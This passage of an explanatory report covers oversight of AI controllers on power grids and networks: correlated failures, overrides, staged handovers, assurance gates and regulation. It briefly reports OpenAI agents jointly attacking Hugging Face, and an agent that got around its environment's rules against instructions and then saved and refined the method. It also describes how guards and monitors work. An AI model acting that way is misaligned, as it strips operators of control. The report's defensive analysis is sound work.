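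The idea would fit the Amazon outage well. The Enactor already assumed that its plan was the newest, and rechecking this at the moment of each change would have stopped the old plan from overwriting the new one. The idea would have been much less useful in Virginia, where the utility and the data centres had no shared layer through which to send their decisions.

A shared layer can also become a shared point of failure. During the Amazon outage, the company's support site could bypass its account-checking system if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. An assurance layer working from wrong measurements could similarly block many controllers.

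### Copies of one AI model

If an operator installs the same AI model at many sites, simultaneous errors are more likely than with controllers that fail independently. Reliability engineers quantify this effect with a beta factor, the share of each unit's failures that come from a cause common to all the units.

Suppose ten controllers each manage 600 megawatts of batteries, and each makes a serious error in 1% of hours. The operator's reserve is 3,000 megawatts, so six simultaneous errors in the same direction would exceed it. If the errors are independent, six or more controllers will fail in the same hour about once in half a million years. If a tenth of each controller's errors come from a shared cause, all ten will fail together about once every six weeks. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so an operator who only counts errors would miss the difference.

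The beta factor depends largely on what triggers the error. Amazon switched off its faulty automation worldwide, which suggests that many regions had the same defect. Only one region failed, because the trigger was a coincidence of timing there. In Virginia, many data centres experienced the same series of voltage dips, and because their settings were similar, they disconnected from the grid together. Copies of an AI model would face both kinds of trigger. A garbled local measurement might mislead one copy, while a wrong weather forecast, a faulty update or a malicious document could mislead them all.

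Copies can also cause trouble by making the same sensible choice. If a link fails and ten agents independently move their traffic to the best remaining route, they may overload it. Random delays help with this and with mass reconnection. If the 10,000 servers spread their requests randomly over ten minutes, about 17 requests would arrive each second, well below the system's capacity of 100.

Using models from different suppliers should reduce shared errors, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that it is unlikely to eliminate them. Eliminating them is even less likely if the developers train their models on much of the same data.

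The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show that many copies can join in the same harmful behaviour. Because they exchanged messages, we can't tell from this case whether they shared a tendency to act that way or persuaded or coordinated with one another. An operator can test for a shared tendency by running the copies in a simulator without contact between them, giving each the measurements its own site would have received on the same difficult day. If the copies make errors together more often than their separate error rates predict, the operator should keep enough reserve to cover a joint failure.

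## Taking control back

Enough reserve to cover a joint failure only delays the need to take authority away from the controllers. Taking it away works only if people notice the trouble, understand it well enough to act and have time to do so. They also need a working override and another way to run the network. Each of these conditions has failed on a real network.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. In practice, this leaves staff to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

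When a process is automated, staff get worse at running it by hand and find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge observed that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned under manual control, and that their successors would lack that experience. She noted that some plant staff arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have time to do. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on training.

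Later studies mostly support her, though some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Without automation, the pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. A grid dispatcher who has approved an agent's voltage settings for three years may likewise still know how to send a setting but be out of practice at choosing one.

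More recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

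### Noticing that something is wrong

People are poor at watching a machine that usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. They caught nearly all of them when they had no other task.

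In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some students in a flight simulation had a computer aid as well as the gauges, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable.

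Grid staff have training and colleagues that these volunteers lacked, so the percentages don't transfer directly. But they are a reason to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. If a designer assumes that a reviewer will stop 95 of every 100 wrong recommendations and the reviewer stops only 35, then 65 reach the network instead of 5.

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, staff at the utility FirstEnergy missed the trouble because their alarm software had failed. The final report of the joint American and Canadian task force, published in 2004, traced the start of the blackout to the area around Cleveland and Akron, where FirstEnergy ran the grid.

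| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | FirstEnergy's alarm program stops working |
| 2:41 pm | The server running it fails and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 pm | The backup fails |
| 3:05 pm | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 pm | A second line does the same |
| 3:41 pm | A third line does the same |
| 4:06 pm | A fourth major line disconnects, and the cascade soon spreads beyond Ohio |
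| 4:13 pm | The cascade is largely over |

The control-room screens stayed on, so the absence of alarms seemed to mean that nothing was wrong. The backup server didn't help because it took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else. Computer staff received automatic messages about the servers and restarted them, but didn't check with the control room that the alarms worked again. Neighbouring companies phoned to report line trouble, which the control-room staff could not reconcile with their own screens. They did not recognise that their computers were failing until about 3:42 pm, almost an hour and a half after the alarms stopped.

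The regional coordinator should have provided a second view, but an analyst had switched off the automatic updates of its grid model to fix an error and forgotten to switch them back on.

The task force found that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped might have prevented the blackout. The blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts of demand and left some 50 million people without power.

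Staff can spot warning signs of lost control even when no alarm sounds. Having no alarms during a busy hour is one such sign, and a test alarm every minute would show whether the alarm system still works. Other signs are measurements that stop changing, breakers whose positions don't match the commands, and telephone calls about trouble that isn't on the screen. Staff should also worry if a controller keeps reversing their corrections, or if an AI agent looks for another route to the same equipment after a guard has refused its request.

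A controller can also hide a problem by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned. Suppose the voltage agent has 200 megavars available and needs 50 to hold its target on Monday, 120 on Wednesday and 190 on Friday. The voltage hasn't moved all week, but the agent has only 10 megavars left. An alarm on the remaining megavars would have sounded days before one on voltage.

Reviewers' behaviour can also be a warning. If their average time to approve a command falls from 90 seconds to five, they have probably stopped examining the commands.

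### Working out the cause

Staff may notice a failure immediately without knowing what caused it. In November 2026, Microsoft, the American air traffic control network and JPMorgan Chase had failures within five days of each other, and some people suspected that AI was the cause.

On the afternoon of 13 November, radio and radar data became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for traffic between airports. The agency stopped nearly all departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 pm. Days earlier, it had introduced an AI tool for planning air traffic across the country. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Transportation Secretary Unable to Explain Why Air Traffic Control Systems Were Updated* that it was still unclear whether the tool had played any part. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that it had.

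The FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related" the next day, according to The Tribune's *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage*. At the same briefing, he said the technical cause was still unknown.

The FAA administrator gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from L3Harris, the company that runs the network, had failed to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line prevented the device from configuring itself. He eventually forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signalling over a backup copper line. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*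 reports that older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

The parties still disagree about responsibility. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the new device, told Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*) that it worked "exactly as it was configured". According to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*, Duffy blamed a configuration error and said that L3Harris had not monitored the network adequately during the work, and that the FAA's own monitoring needed to improve. All of them have a reason to shift blame and Bedford's findings were preliminary, but none of their accounts involves AI.

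Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and disrupted email and other office services for about a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect that made gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect had been in service worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, it came from a July software fix, and load tests missed it because they ran on weaker machines, where it was less severe. Then the Teams messaging service moved its traffic onto the same gateway while nearly 14% of the servers were out of service, and American traffic reached its daily peak.

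As servers failed, automatic equipment sent their users to the remaining ones, which failed in turn. In less than two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved. A Microsoft executive first attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue, but the company's later report attributes it to planned maintenance.

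JPMorgan Chase attributed its delayed transactions on 16 November to a software bug. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* describes the bank's incident and those at Microsoft and the FAA as unrelated. The bank's explanation is the hardest of the three to assess because it doesn't identify a mechanism that an outsider could check.

Timing was the main argument for a common cause. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) quotes a Republican senator who said that if the week's failures were a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. But large networks fail often, and people who look for failures after a dramatic one will find more. The detailed explanations from Microsoft and the FAA are much better evidence than the dates. The critics do have a point about early denials. Bri Frost, who works for a cybersecurity company, says in Sunnucks' *Tech outages spark fears about cyber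 attacks, machine learning malware* (2026) that companies usually rule out an attack before anyone has finished investigating, and lose trust as a result.

An operator that uses AI agents will find it harder to establish who did what on its network unless it prepares. It needs a log that the agents can't edit, showing which program or person sent each command, which measurements the command was based on, and whether the equipment carried it out. If an agent and an engineer share an account, nobody can tell afterwards which of them opened a breaker.

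People can sometimes regain control before they understand the cause. L3Harris stabilised the air traffic network by blocking two sites, one in Arkansas and one in Texas, that were sending unusual traffic. Bedford explained the failure more than two weeks later. The FAA also disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. An override should let staff isolate one controller or one district on suspicion, because proof may take weeks.

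### How much time people have

People can stop a cascade only if they notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act before the damage is done. Suppose staff need one minute to notice a problem, five to understand it and two to decide. In 2011, San Diego's utility could have disconnected 240 megawatts of demand in two and a half minutes. If acting takes that long, the whole response takes ten and a half minutes.

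| Event | Time available | Could people have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | About 0.1 seconds | No |
| San Diego area after its separation from the western grid, 2011 | 17 seconds | No |
| Iberian grid after the first large disconnection, 2025 | 27 seconds | No |
| San Diego area before the separation, 2011 | 11 minutes | Barely |
| Ohio between the first and fourth line losses, 2003 | 61 minutes | Yes |

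The estimate of ten and a half minutes is optimistic because it assumes that the alarms work, that someone with the authority to act is present, and that nobody is busy with another emergency.

An average takeover time hides how much people differ. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take the wheel back when there was no danger, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed for the average driver would not give slower drivers enough time, and working out what is wrong with a power grid is much harder than taking back a steering wheel.

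Anything that has to happen within a few minutes must therefore be automatic. On a grid, this includes disconnecting faulty lines, releasing fast reserves, and disconnecting customers when frequency collapses. It also includes blocking a command at the guard and switching to a fallback when a controller crashes or breaks its limits. None of this requires AI, and simple equipment is usually better because engineers can work out in advance exactly when it will act, though the San Onofre scheme shows that they have to actually do this analysis.

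People can handle slower problems, such as a controller whose settings drift over several hours, and they should decide when to reconnect customers. With preparation, they can also respond to some faster problems. If staff have already agreed which 1,500 megawatts of demand to disconnect and can do it with one command, they avoid most of the time they would otherwise spend deciding and acting.

### Overrides that depend on the network

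An override can fail if it depends on the network that has broken. When a maintenance command took down Facebook's backbone in October 2021, engineers could not reach the data centres remotely. Facebook reported that the separate network meant for such emergencies was also down, and that the failure had broken many of the internal tools used to investigate outages. Engineers had to travel to the sites, where security measures slowed them down.

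In July 2022, a similar failure at Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, cut off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners (2024), a consultancy that reviewed the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment depended on the core network that had crashed. Many of the staff who had to fix it also relied on Rogers for their phones and internet. Staff took about 14 hours to identify the cause. The faulty change was the sixth of seven stages in an upgrade. After the earlier stages succeeded, Rogers' risk-scoring method had lowered the upgrade's risk rating from high to low.

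An override for a grid agent needs its own communications link, power supply and login, and the agent must not be able to change any of them. The operator should test the override by disconnecting the main network, because a diagram may not show that two links share a cable or an account server. A switch at the equipment is the most dependable override, but staff may need hours to visit hundreds of battery sites. A site that loses contact with the control room can also stop following the agent's commands and return gradually to its schedule, as it does when a command expires.

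### Switching off a controller is a disturbance

Suppose an AI controller is balancing a grid by discharging 800 megawatts from batteries. If staff shut the controller down and the batteries stop, the grid loses as much power as if an 800-megawatt plant had tripped. On the grid used earlier to illustrate control barrier functions, each 100 megawatts of shortage made the frequency fall by 0.02 hertz per second. Losing 800 megawatts would make it fall by 0.16 hertz per second, so without other reserves it would drop from 60 hertz to 59.5 in about three seconds. If the batteries were charging at 800 megawatts instead, stopping them would create a surplus of that size.

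| Method of removal | What happens to the 800 megawatts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the batteries | The grid loses it at once | Frequency falls before slower plants respond |
| Hold the last output | It continues until the batteries are empty | Output no longer follows demand |
| Reduce it by 50 megawatts a minute | It reaches zero after 16 minutes | Too slow if the output itself is causing harm |
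| Transfer to a fallback | A simpler program takes over | The fallback may share the controller's bad measurements |

Staff can lock out the controller immediately without abruptly cutting the power from the batteries. The battery equipment then follows a fixed ramp or a simple response to local frequency. This fallback has to be running already, with its own measurements, because a program that takes five minutes to start is too slow when a loss of power matters within three seconds.

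The operator also needs enough reserve power to replace what is lost when a controller is removed. If the grid's largest plant, at 3,000 megawatts, has just tripped, removing a controller that supplies 800 megawatts raises the total loss to 3,800. If ten copies each supply 800 megawatts and staff suspect a fault in the model they share, removing all ten at once would cut 8,000 megawatts. Staff would have to remove them a few at a time, leaving the other suspect copies in control in the meantime.

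Any one model should supply less balancing than the reserves and the fallback can replace. This limit conflicts with the aim of operators who buy the controller so that they can pay for fewer reserves, as they often do. The controller becomes harder to switch off with each power plant that the operator retires because the controller performs well.

A communications network has the same problem with traffic. When 14% of Microsoft's gateway servers were out of service, each of the others had to carry about 16% more. With 80% gone, each remaining server would have faced five times its normal load from the same demand. Restarting servers didn't help at first, because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure, and the usual fix, undoing a recent change, didn't work quickly on a defect that was several months old. Engineers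 had to take servers out in groups, restore the older code and then bring them back.

Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered much earlier than Exchange Online, the email service, because they could move to another gateway and Exchange Online could not.

Restoring service can disturb the power supply too. During Facebook's outage, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts. Engineers brought services back gradually because a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the software again. The company says regular drills in recovering from the loss of large parts of the network helped the engineers manage the increasing load.

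A grid operator could hold similar drills by running one region on its fallback for a few hours each month, starting on quiet days when reserves are plentiful. Staff would set voltages themselves and keep the skills Bainbridge expected them to lose. The operator would also find out whether the fallback still works after the latest changes to the grid. The region would cost more to run during those hours, and a mistake could cut off customers. Simulator training avoids that risk and can include emergencies too dangerous to stage, but it can't show that the real override link works.

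## Deciding when to widen or withdraw authority

An operator who can run the network without the automated controller can hand over authority in small steps and undo any step that goes badly. Each step needs evidence gathered beforehand, people willing to sign off on it, and a written list of events that would lead the operator to reverse it.

### A staged handover

The voltage agent might go through five stages.

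| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Who signs | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shadow running | Write commands to a log | Hazard analysis and simulator tests, including rare events | Designer | A harmful command in the log |
| 2, advice | Recommend settings, which staff enter themselves | A year of logs, including a winter | Control-room manager | A harmful recommendation |
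| 3, approval | Send a command once staff approve it | Staff catch most of the errors planted among its recommendations | Manager and an independent engineer | Staff start to miss planted errors |
| 4, narrow autonomy | Act alone at two substations, within a cap | Analysis of the worst permitted sequence, and successful override and fallback drills | The same two and the head of operations | A failed drill, or an attempt to get around the guard |
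| 5, wider autonomy | Act alone across the region, within a cap | A clean record at stage 4, and joint tests of all copies | The same three and the regional reliability coordinator | Two copies making the same error |

The planted errors are deliberately wrong recommendations that the software blocks even if someone approves them. Without these errors, an operator can't tell whether staff approve 99% of recommendations because the agent is good or because nobody reads them. The table has no stage where the agent acts unless someone vetoes it, because the agent would then act whenever staff were too busy to respond.

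The designer wants customers to use the product, and the manager may have a savings target, so at least one signature should come from someone who gains nothing from the handover. Withdrawing authority should be much easier, so anyone on shift should be able to move the agent back a stage immediately, on suspicion alone. Restoring the authority should take the same signatures as granting it.

### How fast authority can grow

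The evidence an operator needs depends on how much damage the controller could do. Let B be the average loss, in megawatts of disconnected demand per year, that the operator will accept from the controller's mistakes. After T years without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/T a year. If the worst permitted sequence would disconnect L megawatts, the average loss stays within B as long as

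L ≤ B × T / 3

With B at 30 megawatts a year, one clean year supports authority over 10 megawatts, three years support 30, and ten years support 100. Authority should grow even more slowly if large blackouts do more damage per megawatt than small ones.

Few operators will wait ten years before trusting a controller with 100 megawatts. They can collect evidence faster by running it at several sites, provided that failures at those sites are independent. They can also reduce L by adding a guard or a quicker override, so that the same commands could do less damage.

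The formula assumes that the controller behaves the same way after its authority grows, but staff may not know how it will use the larger commands that a cap used to block. They should therefore watch it most closely in the first weeks of a new stage.

### When to withdraw authority

A single event, such as a harmful command reaching the equipment, can justify withdrawing authority. Other warning signs matter only when they become frequent, so the operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose the guard normally refuses ten of the agent's commands a day, and each refusal is independent of the others. The table shows how different thresholds would work.

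| Refusals in a day that trigger withdrawal | False alarms at the normal rate | Chance per day of noticing that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | One every 12 days | 90% |
| 20 | One every 290 days | 53% |
| 25 | One every 58 years | 16% |

With a threshold of 15, staff would keep removing a healthy controller, and each removal disturbs the network. With 25, they would probably take about a week to notice a real change. A threshold of 20 is a reasonable compromise if two days of doubled refusals would do little harm. In practice, refusals cluster on difficult days, so false alarms would be more common than the table shows.

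Authority shouldn't return automatically when the number of refusals falls, because the agent could end up repeatedly gaining and losing control, like the radio carrier that two applications kept switching on and off.

### What an update resets

A software update or a change to the network makes some of the evidence obsolete, but the operator rarely has to gather all of it again.

| Change | Evidence that still counts | Evidence to collect again |
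|---|---|---|
| A new language model in the agent | Tests of the cap, guard and override | Simulator tests, shadow running and operating record |
| A higher cap or a new command | Record of the agent's existing commands | Hazard analysis, worst permitted sequence and fallback drills |
| A large solar plant or data centre joins the region | Tests of the override link and access rights | Hazard analysis, the guard's grid model and simulator tests |
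| New control-room screens or staff | Tests of the agent alone | Planted errors and takeover drills |

A proof that the cap works survives a change of language model because the cap doesn't depend on the model.

The old version can keep its authority while the new one runs in shadow. The operator can also replay recorded situations to the new version and compare its decisions with the old version's. If they match in 99,600 of 100,000 situations, staff need to judge only the other 400. Replay works less well for a language model, which may give different answers to the same question. Replay also can't show how the network would have responded to a different command.

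Frequent updates also add risk. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that testing misses, twelve monthly updates have a 22% chance of introducing at least one, compared with 8% for four quarterly updates. The advantage of quarterly updates shrinks if each is larger and riskier, and an urgent security fix may be too important to delay.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google made a handover of this kind in its data centres. Software first recommended changes to the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to apply them. The recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

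In 2018, Google let software control the cooling in its data centres directly, where it had previously only recommended changes. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that staff had found the recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints.

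Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for an AI system that controlled equipment in a data centre. The system discarded actions it was not confident about. It checked the rest against limits set by the staff, and the data centre's local control system checked them again before acting. The cloud software and the building stayed in constant communication, and continuous monitoring checked for violations. After a violation, the equipment moved automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules served as a backup, and staff could override the AI at any time.

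Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. Savings started at 12% and rose to about 30% over nine months, and the company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Google therefore let the software act without approval but limited what it could do. A grid operator could likewise lower a controller's cap on the day the controller begins to act alone.

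The system surprised the staff by learning to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This was harmless and useful, but a designer should still check that each new strategy falls within the conditions the safety constraints were meant to cover.

Gamble and Gao report no failures, but they don't say how often staff overrode the system or how often it fell back to the neutral state. Nine months without a failure at one site would rule out only a failure rate above about one every three months. Google owned both the software and the buildings, so it would have paid for most mistakes itself. The system also acts in five-minute steps, and a grid emergency develops much faster than that.

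*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes later trials in which DeepMind and Google tested a learned controller on the live cooling systems of two other facilities. The controller cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. The paper also reports difficulty evaluating the controller and keeping it within its constraints, so new evidence was still needed elsewhere despite the success in Google's own buildings.

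### Runtime Assurance Contracts

A staged handover changes a controller's authority every few months or years. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract" to adjust that authority from one action to the next. The contract specifies which actions an agent may take alone, which need review and which it may never take. It also names the reviewers, sets their deadline and defines the record required for each step.

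The central part is a set of mandatory checks, or gates. For the voltage agent, these might be whether its measurements are fresh, whether this software version has approval, and whether a reviewer is available. Each gate gives g = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure or an unknown result. The agent may act only if

g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ = 1

If any gate gives 0, the agent has to try again, switch to another component, refer the decision to a person, wait in a safe state or stop. A perfect result on one gate can't make up for a failure on another.

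A scoring system can let an agent act on stale measurements. Suppose it adds 0.45 for stale measurements, 0.30 for an unapproved version and 0.25 for a missing reviewer, and refuses an action when the total reaches 0.6. Stale measurements alone score only 0.45, so the agent may act on them, whereas gates would refuse the action on any one warning. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings like these, scoring matches the gates in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which here is 0.25.

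He tested both rules on an AI agent that writes software, with 174 constructed cases, half of them faulty. With the weights and threshold above, which came from a software vendor's example, scoring let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. The gates let through seven of the 24 at first and none after he repaired them. With better settings, chosen in hindsight, scoring matched the gates.

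A harder test used 124 new cases written by an AI model that had not seen how the gates worked and came from a different company than the model that had helped build them. The gates let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions in these cases. Excluding faults that the gates were not meant to catch or that came from errors in the test, they still missed 16 of 62. The retuned scoring system missed the same 16. Like a guard whose safe set omits voltage, neither rule can respond to a danger that nothing checks for.

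Zabolotnii also ties each approval to the exact versions of the software, rules and information that the reviewer saw, so a change to any of them cancels the approval. The full contract made the right decision in all 18 scripted sequences of events, while a variant that kept old approvals after such changes did so in 13. But in another test, a separately written program with the same features matched the contract on all 72 actions, so the results support tracking versions and reviewers, not this particular design. All the tests used artificial cases, and none involved a power grid or a communications network.

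If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the contract requires the agent to wait or stop. Where review is mandatory, the agent may never treat silence as approval. Zabolotnii acknowledges that waiting can itself do harm, so a grid operator would still need a tested fallback.

He also recounts an incident in which an agent that saved its own skills between sessions found a way around the rules of its environment. It used the workaround despite being told not to, then saved the method and refined it. Such an agent can change without anyone releasing an update. An operator who wants version numbers to show whether the agent has changed has to freeze its memory or treat each change to that memory as a new version.

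### The CISA guidance

The most specific official advice on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as breakers and pumps.

The agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Before choosing AI, an operator should consider whether an established technology would do the job. The operator should test the AI on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic systems, including real hardware, before putting it on the live network.

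Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum performance or safety standard for the AI's output. They should plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and log its actions under an identity separate from any person's. CISA prefers designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network. An agent that only gives advice can work that way, but one that sends commands needs some way to reach the control network.

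The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures, so an operator still has to decide how much active control is too much and what threshold should end it. CISA gives delay as one reason to limit AI control, and a language model in a distant data centre may be too slow. But a person is even slower, so the realistic alternative for responding to a cascading failure is simpler automation.

### The EU AI Act

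The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for grid and telecom controllers don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement in the spring to modify the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the package entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for this category of high-risk system to 2 December 2027.

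The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or supplying electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. A switch that simply cuts the power would be a poor way to meet that last requirement when a controller is supplying 800 megawatts from batteries.

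The Act doesn't make clear which controllers count as safety components. Its definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. But one of its recitals, which guide interpretation, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A guard fits that description better than the dispatch controller it checks.

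The Act doesn't cap what a high-risk system may command. It requires suppliers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. This could lead them to add limits, but they choose the limits and generally assess their own compliance in this category. Because an update can make old evidence obsolete, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning and the supplier planned and assessed the change in advance.

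### NERC's standards

NERC wrote its mandatory North American standards for people and conventional equipment. One of them, PER-003, requires grid operators to staff real-time positions with certified people, but it does not determine what an AI system working beside them may do.

NERC's standard on remedial action schemes comes closer to limiting authority because it requires a review before a scheme enters service. It would cover an AI controller that worked as such a scheme, but probably not one that adjusted voltages or traded battery power all day.

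Utility Dive has reported concerns that AI could bypass human decisions and cause the failures it is supposed to prevent. An Nvidia executive told the publication that people will remain in the loop for now, but his assurance is not binding, and Nvidia sells the chips that run such systems.

### American state laws

Montana legislators replaced a limit on control with a requirement for a document. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) originally required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. The original bill also required users to test a fallback, review their plans every year, and consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause.

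MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The version the Montana Legislature passed requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The user writes the policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements also meets the requirement.

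The duty applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. The Act also exempts networking technologies, which might exclude much of the AI that runs communications networks. State and local government may restrict computing only for a compelling reason and in a narrowly tailored way under the Act, so a Montana agency that wanted to cap a controller's authority would first have to meet that test.

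The Ohio General Assembly has considered a similar bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*. In the version that a House committee approved, the policy could come before deployment or within a reasonable time afterwards. New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

California considered a much stricter rule. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces successive versions of the bill, which would first have banned AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. Lawmakers then changed it to require state agencies to have a person monitor such AI in real time and approve each action beforehand. A later version let an agency use periodic reviews instead if its oversight staff found that approval would substantially disrupt the system. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer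 Protection, *SB 833*, 2025), but it stalled in an Assembly committee in August 2026. It would not have applied to private utilities.

The exception addressed a real difficulty. If a person had spent 90 seconds reviewing each of T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments during the January storm, the work would have taken 750 hours. But an agency's staff could have applied the exception to the fast, busy controllers that are hardest to supervise.

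### Which rules limit authority

| Rule | Status | Does it limit what a controller may do? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Yes, but without figures |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for high-risk safety components | No cap, but people must be able to stop the system |
| NERC standard on remedial action schemes | Binding | Yes, through review of a scheme's effects before it enters service |
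| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding | No, it requires a policy after deployment |
| Ohio's bill | Proposal | No, it requires a policy |
| California's SB 833 | Stalled | Yes, through approval of each action, with an exception |

Of these, only the NERC standard both binds operators now and requires someone to examine, before a controller starts running, what it could do to the grid.

A risk policy can lead a company to discover that its agent shares an engineer's account, and a stop function limits how long a slow failure lasts. But neither would keep a controller from swinging 12,000 megawatts of batteries in 24 seconds. A regulator who wanted to prevent that could require each operator to state the worst sequence of commands its controller is allowed to send and show that the network would survive it, while leaving the choice of technology to the operator.

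### The cost of waiting

Strict rules can also cause harm by delaying automation that a grid needs. *NERC warns AI data centers threaten grid reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports NERC's warning that large computing sites can disconnect faster than conventional operators can respond. The American Public Power Association (2026) summarises NERC's latest annual review, which found that reliability had measurably improved but that new risks left less room for error. In Spain, requiring a person to approve each switching of a reactor would preserve the delay that contributed to the blackout.

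How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the unreviewed system is. Suppose a region has a 2% chance of a blackout each year, and automatic reactor switching would cut that to 1%, but the version available today has a hidden fault that adds 0.5 percentage points. Over ten years, the expected number of blackouts is 0.15 if the region installs that version now and 0.12 if it waits two years for a review that removes the fault. Waiting is better if the review takes less than five years. If the fault adds only 0.1 percentage points, the review has to take less than one year. NERC's reviewers normally have four months, so waiting for their review would be worthwhile in both cases.

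Much useful automation doesn't have to wait for rules on AI. Simple equipment could have switched the Spanish reactors, and advice from AI needs no authority over the network. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a way to give staff faster information and recommendations during critical moments. The case against strict rules is therefore strongest for tasks that are too fast for people and too complicated for simple equipment, such as coordinating thousands of batteries during a disturbance.

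A regulator can shorten the delay for those tasks by scaling the review to the controller's authority, much as NERC already does for the testing of remedial action schemes. A battery controller limited to 10 megawatts could start after a short check and build a record, while one controlling a whole region would need a full review first.
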